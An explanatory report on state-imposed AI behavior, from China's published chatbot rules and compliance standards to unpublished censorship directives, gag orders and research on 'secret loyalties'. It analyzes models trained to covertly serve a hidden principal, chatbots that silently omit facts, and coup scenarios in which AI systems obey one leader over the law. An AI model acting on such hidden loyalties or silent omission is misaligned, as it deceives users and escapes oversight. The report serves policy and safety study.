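# Government-imposed behavior in AI models: public mandates, secret orders and hidden loyalties

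## What counts as a mandate, a compelled behavior and a secret loyalty

Governments influence how AI models behave by passing laws on what chatbots may tell users, instructing the companies that run them, setting conditions in purchase contracts and pressuring executives in private. The companies then adjust their products to comply. Some of this happens openly and some doesn't, and users often can't tell which. AI safety researchers have begun to worry about models with a "secret loyalty", which someone has deliberately made to serve an actor the users don't know about. That actor could be a state. Whether a state-imposed behavior is an open policy or a secret loyalty depends on what is hidden and from whom.

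Suppose a user asks three AI assistants which newspapers the government closed last year. The first declines to answer and names the statute that restricts reporting on the closures. The second lists four of the nine newspapers as if the list were complete. The third answers just as smoothly, but an intelligence agency has ordered its maker to change how the assistant handles this subject, and the law forbids the maker to tell anyone about the order.

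Silent omission has a real counterpart in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) audited the model and found few outright refusals, but on politically sensitive prompts its reasoning contained material that the answer left out. Real refusals that name a statute seem harder to find. Censored Planet, a research lab that measures internet censorship, tested Chinese chatbot services and recorded blocking messages that included "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope" and bare error codes, which give the user no legal reason. The assistant under the secret order is hypothetical, and if a real one existed, its maker couldn't lawfully confirm it.

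### The definition, clause by clause

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) sets out a research agenda on secret loyalties and defines the term. A model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests, and nobody discloses this during regular operations to operators (the businesses and agencies that deploy the model), auditors (the people who test it), users or other affected parties. The paper calls the favored actor the principal, and its first example of a principal is an adversary nation-state.

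The word "intentionally" excludes behavior that arises by accident. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a paper on how censors can reuse the methods that make models safe, points out that even Western models censor themselves to some extent when a user writes in Simplified Chinese. The Chinese government has heavily shaped the text available for training in that language, and the models learned its gaps. Nobody at the companies that built them intended this, so it isn't a loyalty of theirs. But the definition doesn't specify whose intention counts. If a government shaped public text in order to influence foreign models, the behavior would be intentional on the government's part, even though the developers knew nothing about it. Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was found in July 2025 to consult Musk's stated views before answering some political questions, which xAI called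 unintended. If that's right, the behavior fell outside the definition even though it looked exactly like loyalty to a principal.

The next part of the definition is "a specific actor's interests". Almost every restriction on a model serves somebody. A refusal to explain bomb-making serves more or less everyone, while China's ban on output "harming the nation's image", which Ball and Hackemann quote, serves a particular state. Many rules fall in between, and whether they serve a specific actor usually depends on their scope. For example, a ban on false claims about election candidates has a principal if it protects only the incumbent, but not if it protects every candidate.

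Ball and Hackemann count a restriction as misuse when it violates internationally recognized human rights, or when it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor contest the decision. The first criterion concerns whether a restriction is wrong, so a government's restriction can meet it even when fully public. The definition of secret loyalty requires concealment, and it would cover a hidden loyalty even to a fairly benign principal.

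Kwon and colleagues place loyalties on two scales, by how wide a range of situations triggers the behavior and by how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do. A canned reply about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre would sit at the low end of both scales. A model that examines every conversation for a chance to help its principal is at the high end.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reserves the term "secret loyalty" for the extreme case of models that scheme on an attacker's behalf without needing a trigger. It puts "systematic ideological bias", such as sentiment favorable to the Chinese Communist Party, in a separate class and ranks it as the least worrying, because standard evaluations find it fairly easily. Under this definition, a chatbot secretly trained to favor a ruling party is merely biased, while under the wider definition it has a secret loyalty. The wider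 definition seems more useful for behavior that states impose, because a bias that an auditor could easily find is still hidden from users who never run an audit.

The clause on disclosure is hard to apply to state cases because it lists several audiences and doesn't settle what happens when only some of them know. In the hypothetical case of the secret order, the maker's lawyers and a few engineers know everything, while the operators and users know nothing. It probably makes sense to consider each audience separately, since the same loyalty can be open to an auditor and secret from the public. Discovery also differs from disclosure. If outside researchers catch a model favoring a ministry, the public learns of it, but the people responsible still haven't disclosed anything.

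A legal change can still compromise a model's integrity. Banerjee and Aarne define the integrity of an AI system as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications", so secrecy alone is enough to violate it. A change that a company makes under a valid legal order is authorized, at least by the state that issued the order, but it is still secret if the company is forbidden to disclose it.

Kwon and colleagues contrast secret loyalties with overt ones, such as a directive that a developer documents in its model spec, the published description of how a model should behave. Regulators, customers and the press may be able to deal with overt loyalties, but secret ones, they argue, need technical defenses because their makers design them to escape such oversight. This contrast fits a hostile intelligence service well, but it fits less well when a regulator itself wants the behavior and the companies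 it regulates aren't free to publish what they did.

### Singular loyalty

An open loyalty can also be dangerous. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. It argues that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse an illegal order, and their reluctance has restrained leaders throughout history. AI systems that replace those people and obey one leader or a small group would remove that restraint. The paper calls such obedience singular loyalty.

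In one Forethought scenario, a popular president announces AI systems for the whole executive branch, with orders to put presidential directives first and run only minimal legal checks. The press protests and officials resign, but the courts allow it and the systems replace the staff, all without any secrecy. In another scenario, military robots must obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody has specified which takes priority when the two conflict, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. Forethought compares a secretly loyal system, by contrast, to a human spy, because it appears to serve the institution while working for someone else.

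Singular loyalty is usually to an officeholder with some claim to obedience, while a secret loyalty can be to anyone, including a foreign government. Disclosure solves only the problem of secret loyalty. If a ministry published a rule that its AI systems must obey the minister before the law, the rule would still be alarming. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also expect that a company leader could use openly obedient systems to produce secretly loyal ones. Their coup scenarios assume AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, and a chatbot that won't discuss a massacre is much less serious than a robot army, but the difference between open obedience and hidden service applies to both.

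### Where a behavior enters the product

A company can change what its assistant says through the training data, fine-tuning, standing instructions or an output filter. Ball and Hackemann compare these stages by cost and depth.

A model first learns from an enormous collection of text chosen by its developers. Changing that text has the deepest effect on the model, but it requires access to the whole training pipeline and a lot of expensive computing. A model can't state a fact that was missing from its training data unless later training or the user supplies it. Fine-tuning is further training, on example answers or on people's ratings of answers, that adjusts how the model responds. It costs less, and the change persists in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, although more training can weaken or remove it.

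The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation, normally out of the user's sight. Rewriting it takes almost no work, and the changes take effect at once. Ball and Hackemann trace shifts in Grok's political tone to such edits, apparently made to bring it closer to Musk's views. An output filter is separate software that blocks or replaces text before or after the user sees it. Financial Times journalists probably saw one at work when Yi-large, a Chinese model, wrote an answer critical of Xi Jinping and a refusal suddenly replaced it.

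In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) writes that DeepSeek-R1's censorship is partly in the model's parameters and partly in filters that the company runs on its own servers for the official app. Because anyone can download the parameters, researchers can run the model without the app and see how much of the censorship remains. They can't do this with a closed model, and Lin calls the boundary between the parameters and the filters there "empirically opaque".

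Lin also warns against treating fine-tuning as a removable mask over a neutral core, since it changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge. A filter that sits outside the parameters and deletes sentences on a ministry's behalf serves the ministry just as well. The definition of secret loyalty should therefore take "the model" to mean the whole product as people use it.

### Five types of government intervention

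Governments can bring about such a change in many ways. In October 2025 the Global Network Initiative, a forum of technology companies, civil-society groups, investors and academics, sorted them into five types in its *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*.

Hard governance means binding laws, regulations and court orders. Examples include the European Union's AI Act and China's requirement that generative AI reflect "core socialist values". Soft governance means non-binding standards and principles, such as Australia's AI Ethics Principles. Investment means public money that steers development, such as India's funding for datasets in local languages. Procurement and usage covers the conditions that governments set as customers. In Chile, for example, public-sector AI projects must follow the state purchasing agency's standards.

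The remaining type, diffuse and informal intervention, covers both energy and education policy, which affect AI only incidentally, and pressure that officials put on AI companies outside any formal procedure. This pressure includes jawboning, in which an official threatens regulation or withholds a benefit to get a company to change its model. The Global Network Initiative notes that informal interventions are often less transparent than other interventions.

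Hard governance needs finer terms because it covers both published statutes and confidential letters to companies. A public mandate is a requirement on model behavior whose text anyone can read. An unpublished directive is an official instruction that applies a public mandate but is not itself published. Compelled assistance is help that a company must by law give to the state, such as handing over data or altering a product. A gag order is a legal ban on revealing that the company received such a demand or what it required. A behavior is compelled, in the strict sense, when the company would break the law by leaving it out. Jawboning does not compel behavior in that sense, though a company subjected to it may feel that it has little choice.

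The five types classify interventions by instrument, which is a poor guide to whether an intervention is public. Hard governance includes both published statutes and orders that the recipient is forbidden to disclose. A purchase condition can appear on a government website or in a classified contract. Informal pressure is usually private, but a president can apply it in a televised speech.

### Four levels that can each be public or secret

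It is easier to judge how public a government-imposed behavior is by looking separately at the rule, the order that applies it, the implementation in the product, and the effect on a given answer.

The rule is the general requirement, for example a statute against undermining national unity. The order applies the rule to a specific case, for example by telling one company to block a particular name or anniversary by Friday. A government can publish the rule and keep every order secret. It may also issue no orders and leave companies to guess what the rule requires, in which case each company decides for itself which topics to suppress.

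The implementation is whatever the company changed in the data, the fine-tuning, the standing instructions or the filter. Ball and Hackemann observe that developers of closed models often publish neither their alignment policies nor the methods and datasets behind them, so the implementation tends to stay hidden even where the law is clear. Open parameters let outsiders test a behavior but do not reveal who asked for it.

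The effect concerns whether a person reading one reply can tell that something is missing or added, and whether they can tell why. A reader can notice the change without knowing the reason for it. For example, the user who watched Yi-large replace its answer knew that something had gone but got no explanation.

Applied to the three assistants, with the added assumption that the omission follows from a published press law, the levels look like this:

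| Level | Refuses and cites the law | Omits silently | Changed under a gag order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Public | Public | Public, if the statute allowing such orders is |
| Order | May be unpublished | May be unpublished | Secret by law |
| Implementation | Usually unpublished | Usually unpublished | Secret |
| Effect on the answer | Visible, with a reason | Invisible | Invisible |

The refusal and the silent omission could follow from the same statute, or even the same order, and differ only in what the reader of the answer learns. The silent omission and the gagged change look identical to users. A researcher who tested both products might find the same newspapers missing without learning whether a ministry, a cautious lawyer or sparse training data was responsible. If asked, the company behind the silent omission can cite the press law and explain what it did, unless another rule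 forbids it, while the company behind the gagged change has to stay silent or lie.

The remaining case, silent omission under a published law, is disputed. It could be called disclosed because anyone can read the statute and expect gaps. But readers learn from the statute only that answers may have gaps, and a reader shown four newspapers can't tell that there were nine.

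## Published law: China's requirement of core socialist values

China's rules for chatbots are a good test of whether a published law can turn silent omission into an open policy, because a large part of them is public. The basic text is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued it jointly with six other agencies on July 10, 2023, and it took effect that August.

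Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses generative AI to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of twelve ideals, which include prosperity, democracy, patriotism and friendliness. It bans incitement to subvert the state or overturn the socialist system, anything that endangers national security or harms the nation's image, incitement to separatism, promotion of terrorism or ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, and "fake and harmful information". The remaining clauses, which resemble rules in many countries, forbid discrimination, protect intellectual property and personal data, and require providers to take "effective measures" to make their services more transparent and accurate. Article 5 encourages, but doesn't require, content that is "positive, healthy, and uplifting".

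Article 9 gives the provider the legal responsibility of a content producer, so it can't excuse a banned sentence by saying that the model wrote it. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, retrain the model to correct the fault and report the matter to the authorities. Inspectors can demand an explanation of the training data and the algorithms. Regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make corrections, and criminal conduct can lead to prosecution.

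### The official justification

In July 2023, the government explained the Measures in a question-and-answer text for journalists, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*. Officials wrote that generative AI had created economic opportunities but had also spread false information, infringed people's rights over their personal data, and caused problems with data security and bias. They cited Xi Jinping's instruction to the Politburo to foster innovation in general AI and guard against its risks. They also presented the Measures as a way of carrying out existing cybersecurity and data laws to protect national security, the public interest and citizens' rights.

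Few governments would object to most of that. But the text gives no separate justification for the political bans. It only repeats the list from Article 4, so a reader has to assume that "national security" and "the public interest" are also the reasons a chatbot mustn't harm the nation's image. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) drew a similar line when it translated *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a February 2024 technical document from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. CSET noted that other countries widely recognize risks such as algorithmic bias and copyright infringement, while the guidance on questions about China's political system and history is specific to the country's tightly censored internet.

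### How a provider complies

Companies need more specific requirements than a phrase like "effective measures" to train a model. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) gives them in numbers. This national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, grew out of TC260's document and took effect on November 1, 2025. Its drafters include DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and 01.AI, the maker of Yi-large, along with several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The companies that helped draft it can hardly claim they didn't know what the state expected. When one of them trains a model to meet the standard, both the company and the state intend the resulting behavior.

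The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, so a company doesn't break the law merely by departing from it. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer of the May 2024 draft for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Bit Wise expected that the standard could still become binding in practice, because developers submit documents based on it when they apply to launch a service.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight fall under core socialist values and closely follow Article 4. They include "harming the national image" and end with a catch-all for any other content that laws or regulations prohibit. Nine risks concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as theft of trade secrets, and seven concern the rights of individuals. The last two cover badly wrong or useless answers from sensitive services, such as medical advice.

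A company that wants to launch a general chatbot must first check a random sample from each source of training data before collecting anything from it. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", meaning that it contains any of the first 29 risks, the company can't use the source. It must check the data again after collection. A source can be a whole website, so if 6 percent of the sampled articles on a foreign newspaper's site harmed the national image, the company couldn't use any of the site. A company that needs foreign data, which here includes data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data.

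It then filters the data it has kept. Under the standard's reference method for checking the result, an assessor reads at least 4,000 items of each type by hand and runs software over at least a tenth of the data. At least 96 percent of the items read by hand must be clean, as must at least 98 percent of the data checked by software.

The company must also train and test the people who label data and write or rate example answers for fine-tuning. A reviewer must approve every example meant to make the model safer. During training, the company must treat the safety of the output as one of the main measures of the model's quality.

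The company must also inspect the model regularly for backdoors and remove any it finds, for instance by further fine-tuning. An assessor verifies this by looking for a detection plan and records of its use, which is a fairly weak check. The requirement presumably targets tampering by outsiders. A trained refusal to discuss separatism would not count as a backdoor, because the same document requires it.

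Before launch, the company builds a list of keywords and three sets of test questions.

| Item | Minimum size | What it must cover | Updated at least | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 entries | 200 for each political-group risk, 100 for each discrimination risk | Weekly | None |
| General test questions | 2,000 | All 31 risks, with 50 each for the political and discrimination groups and 20 each for the rest | Monthly | 90% of answers free of every risk |
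| Questions to refuse | 500 | 20 for each political and discrimination risk | Monthly | At least 95% refused |
| Questions that must be answered | 500 | 20 for each of a range of subjects, including China's political system, history and heroic martyrs | Monthly | At most 5% refused |

The main text of the standard sets the 5 percent limit on sources and the 90 percent pass mark for answers. The sizes of the banks and the pass marks for refusals come from Appendix B, which is labeled "for reference", so meeting them is one accepted way to show compliance and companies may be able to use another.

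Bit Wise interprets the scheme as primarily political censorship, because the keyword library and the refusal questions ignore commercial and privacy risks. The numbers support this, although the "political" group also includes terrorism and pornography, which almost any company would put on its list.

The 90 percent requirement applies to what the standard calls model-generated content, meaning text that comes directly from the model before any other processing. A company therefore can't pass by adding an output filter to an unrestricted model. Most of the restraint has to be in the model's parameters, and the filter catches some of the remaining 10 percent. Lin reported that DeepSeek-R1's censorship lies partly in its parameters, as one would expect under a rule like this, although R1 came out several months before the standard took effect.

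Once the service is running, the company must also screen what users type, using keyword lists and classifiers (models that sort text into categories), and employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. The standard extends this to models that run on the user's device. A phone assistant needs a keyword library on the phone, which the company updates whenever the phone goes online, and the software must keep safety logs that can be uploaded or exported.

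### The duty to answer

A cautious company might prefer its chatbot to refuse every question about Chinese politics. The Standardization Administration of China's standard rules this out. A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to draw out illegal content, and it must answer all others. In the reference test, an assessor takes at least 300 questions from each refusal bank. With 300, the model has to refuse at least 285 of the questions in one bank and no more than 15 in the other. The second bank has to include questions about China's system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography and history. (A model built for a narrow field, say tax advice, may leave some of these subjects out, but then it has to refuse them.)

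The duty on its face limits censorship, since companies can't block the whole subject of China, but answers must still be free of the 31 risks. If the bank contains a question about what the Communist Party has achieved since 1949, the model can't decline it, and an answer that dwells on the famine of 1959 to 1961 might harm the national image. The safest answer leaves the famine out or gives the official account of it. No clause requires this, and the standard even calls for accuracy, which it describes as agreement with "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". That description is reasonable for the natural sciences, but censorship has partly shaped the mainstream perception of contested historical events in China.

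A rule that penalizes both refusals and damaging facts gives companies a reason to practice soft censorship, where a model answers the question but leaves those facts out. The audit of DeepSeek-R1 found few refusals but also silent omissions, which is consistent with that incentive. The audit doesn't prove that the rule caused the omissions, because a company anxious to please the authorities might have chosen them anyway.

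### Filing before launch

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment and a filing from any service that can influence public opinion or mobilize people, which covers almost any general chatbot. A business that builds an app on someone else's filed model only has to register with the local branch of the regulator.

According to Bit Wise, an application includes the company's rules for annotators, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The company may hire an outside agency to run the tests, but industry insiders reported that essentially every company ran its own. The authorities then test the model themselves before launch, so meeting the standard is necessary but may not be sufficient. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, reported that provincial offices often want better scores than the standard requires. It advised clients to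 prepare 5,000 to 10,000 general test questions and to show a refusal rate of at least 97 percent.

Enforcement may be uneven. Bit Wise cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argued that companies could train on forbidden data and hide it from regulators. In a note to its translation of the final standard, CSET also doubted that the tougher provisions were enforceable while Chinese developers compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly. Data rules are probably the easiest to evade, since officials can quickly test a chatbot's answers but can't read through its training data.

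The filing system has grown quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counted 748 filed services at the end of 2025, including 446 added that year. The Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of new filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), put the total at 1,245 by October 31, 2026. Another 955 apps and features that use filed models had been registered.

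### What the public can find out

The Measures, the 31 categories and the pass marks are public, and the regulator publishes information about the services that have filed. An app must display the name of the filed model it uses and its filing or registration number, prominently or on its product page. A user who knows what the number means can tell that the product is subject to Article 4.

The details of how a provider applies the categories stay between the company and the regulator. Neither the Measures nor the standard requires a provider to publish its keywords, test questions, annotation rules or scores. Article 19 requires officials to keep confidential any trade secrets they learn during assessments and inspections, which may well cover keyword lists. Outsiders can't reconstruct a list from the standard either. The minimum quotas for the political and discrimination groups total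 only 2,500 entries, and the company decides how to distribute the other three quarters of the smallest permitted keyword library, so two chatbots could block quite different words and both comply fully.

The standard also calls for weekly updates to the keyword lists in line with "actual cybersecurity requirements", and monitoring staff have to follow national policy. Bit Wise attributes the monthly revision of the test questions to changing censorship directives, which are not in the published law.

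Section 6.2 of the standard covers transparency but doesn't explicitly require providers to tell users that some topics are off limits. It requires a provider to disclose on its website whom the service suits and for what uses, and recommends that it name the underlying model. The provider must also tell users about the service's limitations, summarize its models and algorithms, and explain which personal data it collects and why. A ban on discussing certain events could count as a "limitation", but the assessment method in Appendix B has the assessor check that the website informs users of limitations without specifying any, so a warning that the chatbot sometimes makes mistakes would probably be enough.

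The standard comes closer to giving users notice in its rule on suspensions, which requires a provider to announce that it will take measures such as suspending users who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy information. Users therefore learn that some inputs can lead to suspension, but not which ones. The provider has no such duty for individual answers. When it withholds something, it doesn't have to mark the gap, cite the law or distinguish a refusal from a technical fault. These two texts don't prohibit such a notice, so a provider that omits it is mostly making a choice that the rules permit.

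The published categories give users only a rough idea of where the gaps are. "Harming the national image" might or might not cover a joke about a leader or a statistic on pollution, and users have no published list to consult.

### Services abroad and open-weight models

Article 2 limits the Measures to services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies and universities that develop or use a model without offering it publicly there are exempt, as the official question-and-answer text confirms. A Chinese company's chatbot that serves only customers in Brazil is therefore not covered. Regulators seem to draw the same boundary in newer rules. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* noted that the December 2025 draft on companion chatbots left out products aimed at overseas users. If a foreign service that reaches the mainland public breaks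 the rules, Article 20 requires the regulator to arrange technical measures against it, which in practice can mean blocking.

It is less clear how the rules apply to open-weight models, because neither text directly addresses their release. The Measures regulate services, and the standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interface for people or other software. Uploading a model's parameters for others to download doesn't clearly fit that definition. The most plausible reading is that releasing a model requires no filing, but offering it as a chatbot to the mainland public does. The February 2024 document included an instruction for providers who build on someone else's foundation model to use one that had been filed. Some readers took this as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama, but the national standard omits the instruction.

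The restrictions can still affect users abroad. A developer that releases the same model at home and abroad has already trained it to pass the 90 percent test on raw output, and the effects of that training remain in the parameters. The developer could train a less restricted version for export, but at extra cost. A user in Brazil may therefore get an answer shaped by Article 4, even though the Measures don't require it there and a Brazilian has much less reason than a Chinese user to expect it.

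### Law and enforcement in 2026

In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration began a national campaign against what it considers disorder in AI applications. Its first targets included models that companies had launched without filing, and platforms with weak content filters. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the Beijing law firm Merits & Tree, relays the official results from July. The authorities had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, deleted over 6 million pieces of illegal information and taken down nine open-source datasets. These totals also cover data poisoning and missing labels on AI-generated content, so we can't tell from them how much of the effort went into political speech. They show that regulators will pursue unfiled products on a large scale. The removal of datasets suggests that regulators can also act against open-source material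 even if publishing it requires no filing.

App stores now help enforce the rules. Huawei added a check of AI filings to its store during the campaign. Apple followed in November with a page where developers of AI apps for mainland China submit their compliance documents, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). Existing apps have until January 31, 2027 to submit the documents, and new ones must supply them when they apply. On July 15 the regulator announced that seven services that run on phones, including Apple Intelligence and Samsung's Galaxy AI, had completed their own filings. If Apple and Samsung follow the standard, their phones in China carry the keyword library it prescribes for on-device models.

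New rules for chatbots that imitate human companions came into force on the same day. Their Article 8 contains its own content prohibitions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanised Interactive*. Guidance has expanded too. TC260's non-binding *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in September, makes promoting innovation the first priority and recommends giving development and security equal weight. In an interview published in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called the framework a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company. The interviewer added that it sets out prohibited conduct in downloading and using open-source models, which the Interim Measures had not addressed.

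A full AI law may eventually replace this collection of measures and standards, including the "interim" Measures, now in their fourth year. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reported in May that the cabinet planned to speed up the law, and the state planning agency repeated the promise at the end of July. The national legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* found that no official draft had been published.

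## Unpublished directives beneath a published law

China's Interim Measures forbid a chatbot to harm the nation's image. A filter needs specific names, dates, phrases and pictures to search for, and somebody has to choose them. The government leaves most of that choice to companies and only occasionally sends them specific orders. Neither the orders nor the companies' lists are normally public. Outsiders have learned about them from leaked documents, tests of working chatbots, and attempts to get models to write down their own instructions.

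### From a category to a keyword

Chinese internet companies worked this way long before chatbots. In *Service-Level Censorship*, a study for the online magazine ChinaFile, Batke and Edelson call a deletion censorship only if the government requested it, formally or informally, and the company faces real consequences for refusing. A platform that removes advertisements for its rivals is doing ordinary content moderation.

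Some requests are very precise. In August 2023, authorities told platforms to remove everything about a band called Slap, including lyrics, videos, hashtags, encyclopedia entries and merchandise, and named several of its songs. Posts attacking the band could stay up. Nobody could have worked out either rule from the public categories.

Usually there is no such order. Batke and Edelson found that companies mostly write their own blocklists from judgment and experience, which is why the lists differ between companies and change over time. If the government gave companies a master list, a company could defend itself by showing that a post wasn't on it. Without one, a company is liable for illegal content even if nobody told it the content was illegal, so it has a reason to block anything that might be. Some subjects also couldn't go on a public list. A published ban on discussing the 1989 Tiananmen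 massacre, for example, would remind people of an event the government wants them to forget.

Inside the company, the category becomes a set of rules for software and staff. A worker at a major search engine told an interviewer in 2024 that "concentration camp" isn't sensitive on its own, but becomes sensitive next to "Xinjiang". Software removes the obvious matches before any person sees them, and front-line reviewers then go through more than 10,000 items a day each. Law (2026), in *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship*, argues that the system still needs these people because repression deprives the software of examples. Users who fear punishment censor themselves or invent code words, so the classifiers have little open dissent to learn from. (Nathan Law is a Hong Kong democracy activist and has an obvious stake in the question.)

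New entries can be hard to foresee. In September 2025, microphones at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Chinese platforms soon suppressed discussion of "150 years old". Law also relays a story from a WeChat user who joked to a colleague about immortality. The message stayed visible on the user's desktop but disappeared from the phone and never reached the colleague.

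Officials check whether companies are strict enough. According to purchasing records from 2020, the Cyberspace Administration hired a research institute to build a system that would post forbidden material on commercial platforms and record how the platforms handled it. But companies want lively posts to stay up. Blake Miller, a social scientist whom Batke and Edelson cite, examined censored posts and internal chat logs from Weibo, a microblogging site, and found that platforms sometimes disobeyed directives for commercial reasons. A company's list may therefore be broader than the state wants, because the company is being cautious, or narrower, because censorship drives users away.

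Chatbot makers now work under the same arrangement. Each company chooses its own entries for the keyword library that the TC260 standard describes. At Qihoo 360, a Chinese software company, a filter checks the user's text and the chatbot's reply for sensitive words and disconnects the chat when it finds one. Staff also review conversations by hand and add words to the filter's list.

### Leaked papers

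The best leaked evidence of how companies turn categories into instructions concerns social media. Xiao (2025), in *Leaked files reveal China is using AI to erase history of Tiananmen*, reported for Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, on more than 230 pages of documents leaked by industry insiders. In them, Chinese platforms tell the agencies that manage video creators' accounts to remove any content that depicts state violence. The documents include sample texts, images and videos.

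A 2022 training manual for censors at Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, calls the photograph of a man standing in front of a column of tanks a "subversive picture". It warns that an algorithm may flag anything with the same layout, even one banana and four apples in a line. A Weibo manual from the same year classes the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre as an incident that must "never be shown". Another document says censors have no permanent rule book because government instructions can change daily.

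These papers are good evidence of what platforms told people to do, but weaker evidence of what the government told the platforms, because the platforms wrote them and had strong reason to be overcautious. The manuals were already three years old when the ABC reported on them. Xiao adds that frontline censors use the material to train AI moderation tools under the Cyberspace Administration's direction, but presents this as the ABC's understanding and doesn't quote a document to support it.

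A dataset that came to light in March 2025 involves AI more directly, but its origin is much less certain. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found it on an unsecured server linked to Baidu. Global Voices put its size at 133,000 items and 300 gigabytes. China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) analyzed a small part of it. Each item pairs a news article with the same prompt, which tells a language model to act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator" and sort the article into one of 38 categories for use in "public opinion monitoring services". The prompt gives top priority to military matters, social developments and current affairs. Its only specific example in any category is Taiwan's political situation.

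The China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, thinks the data strongly suggests that Baidu is automating work that human reviewers used to do. That goes further than the evidence, because the group couldn't confirm that Baidu made the dataset. It also found no official rule that uses the three priority categories. Monitoring public opinion is also a commercial business in China, and local governments made up only 57 percent of its clients in 2013. The prompt only sorts articles. Someone might then delete the ones in the sensitive categories, or just write a weekly summary for a county government. The data does prove that someone in China has set up a language model to pick out politically sensitive news on a large scale.

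Another leak, from the Chinese security firm TopSec, surfaced in February 2025. The Washington Times (2025) reported that analysts at the American company SentinelOne had studied more than 7,000 lines of the leaked work logs and code and concluded that TopSec was "likely" enabling content moderation for censorship.

All of this material concerns software, including AI, that is used to censor or monitor what people publish, and none of it sets rules for what a chatbot may answer. No leaked directive to a chatbot maker seems to have surfaced, at least in English-language reporting. Some may exist, but the regulator may not need many because it tests models itself. Many of the test questions are about politically sensitive subjects and Xi, according to The Decoder, which was relaying a Financial Times report. A company whose model fails can work out what officials want without a written order.

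The manuals for posts may not be a reliable guide to the chatbots, even though some of the same companies make both. ByteDance, for instance, owns Douyin and makes the chatbot Doubao. When researchers measured the filters on five Chinese chatbots, Doubao's blocked the least.

### What the filters block

That measurement comes from *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, which Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026. They tested Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen between March 9 and 16, 2025. With three experts on Chinese censorship, they wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions and prepared each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. They asked every service all 240 versions five times, each time in a new chat with web search available.

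The researchers used an automated browser to type the questions and decrypted the traffic between it and the company's server, so they could compare what the server sent with what appeared on the screen. When they asked Qwen who the leader of China was, the server sent a normal answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen showed a message about a connection problem and a warning that the output might contain inappropriate content.

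The traffic also contained labels that the user never sees. Qwen's server marked blocked chats with the code "data-inspection-failed" and indicated whether the input or the output had triggered the block. DeepSeek and Kimi sent similar codes referring to a content filter. These codes leave little doubt that separate software stopped the reply, and that the model hadn't failed or lacked the facts. Doubao and Baidu-Chat sent no such codes, so the researchers had to infer blocking from pop-up notices, stock phrases and answers that broke off.

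The table gives the number of questions that each service blocked in at least one of the five runs.

| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) | All versions (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 (78%) |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 (49%) |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 (37%) |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 (26%) |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 (6%) |

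All five services are subject to Article 4. If the regulator had given them one complete list and they had all applied it, their totals should be much closer together. The spread fits Batke and Edelson's account, in which every company guesses for itself. But the study counted only overt blocking, so it doesn't show that Doubao is the most candid. A company can also restrain a model through training, and the filter doesn't block the resulting answers.

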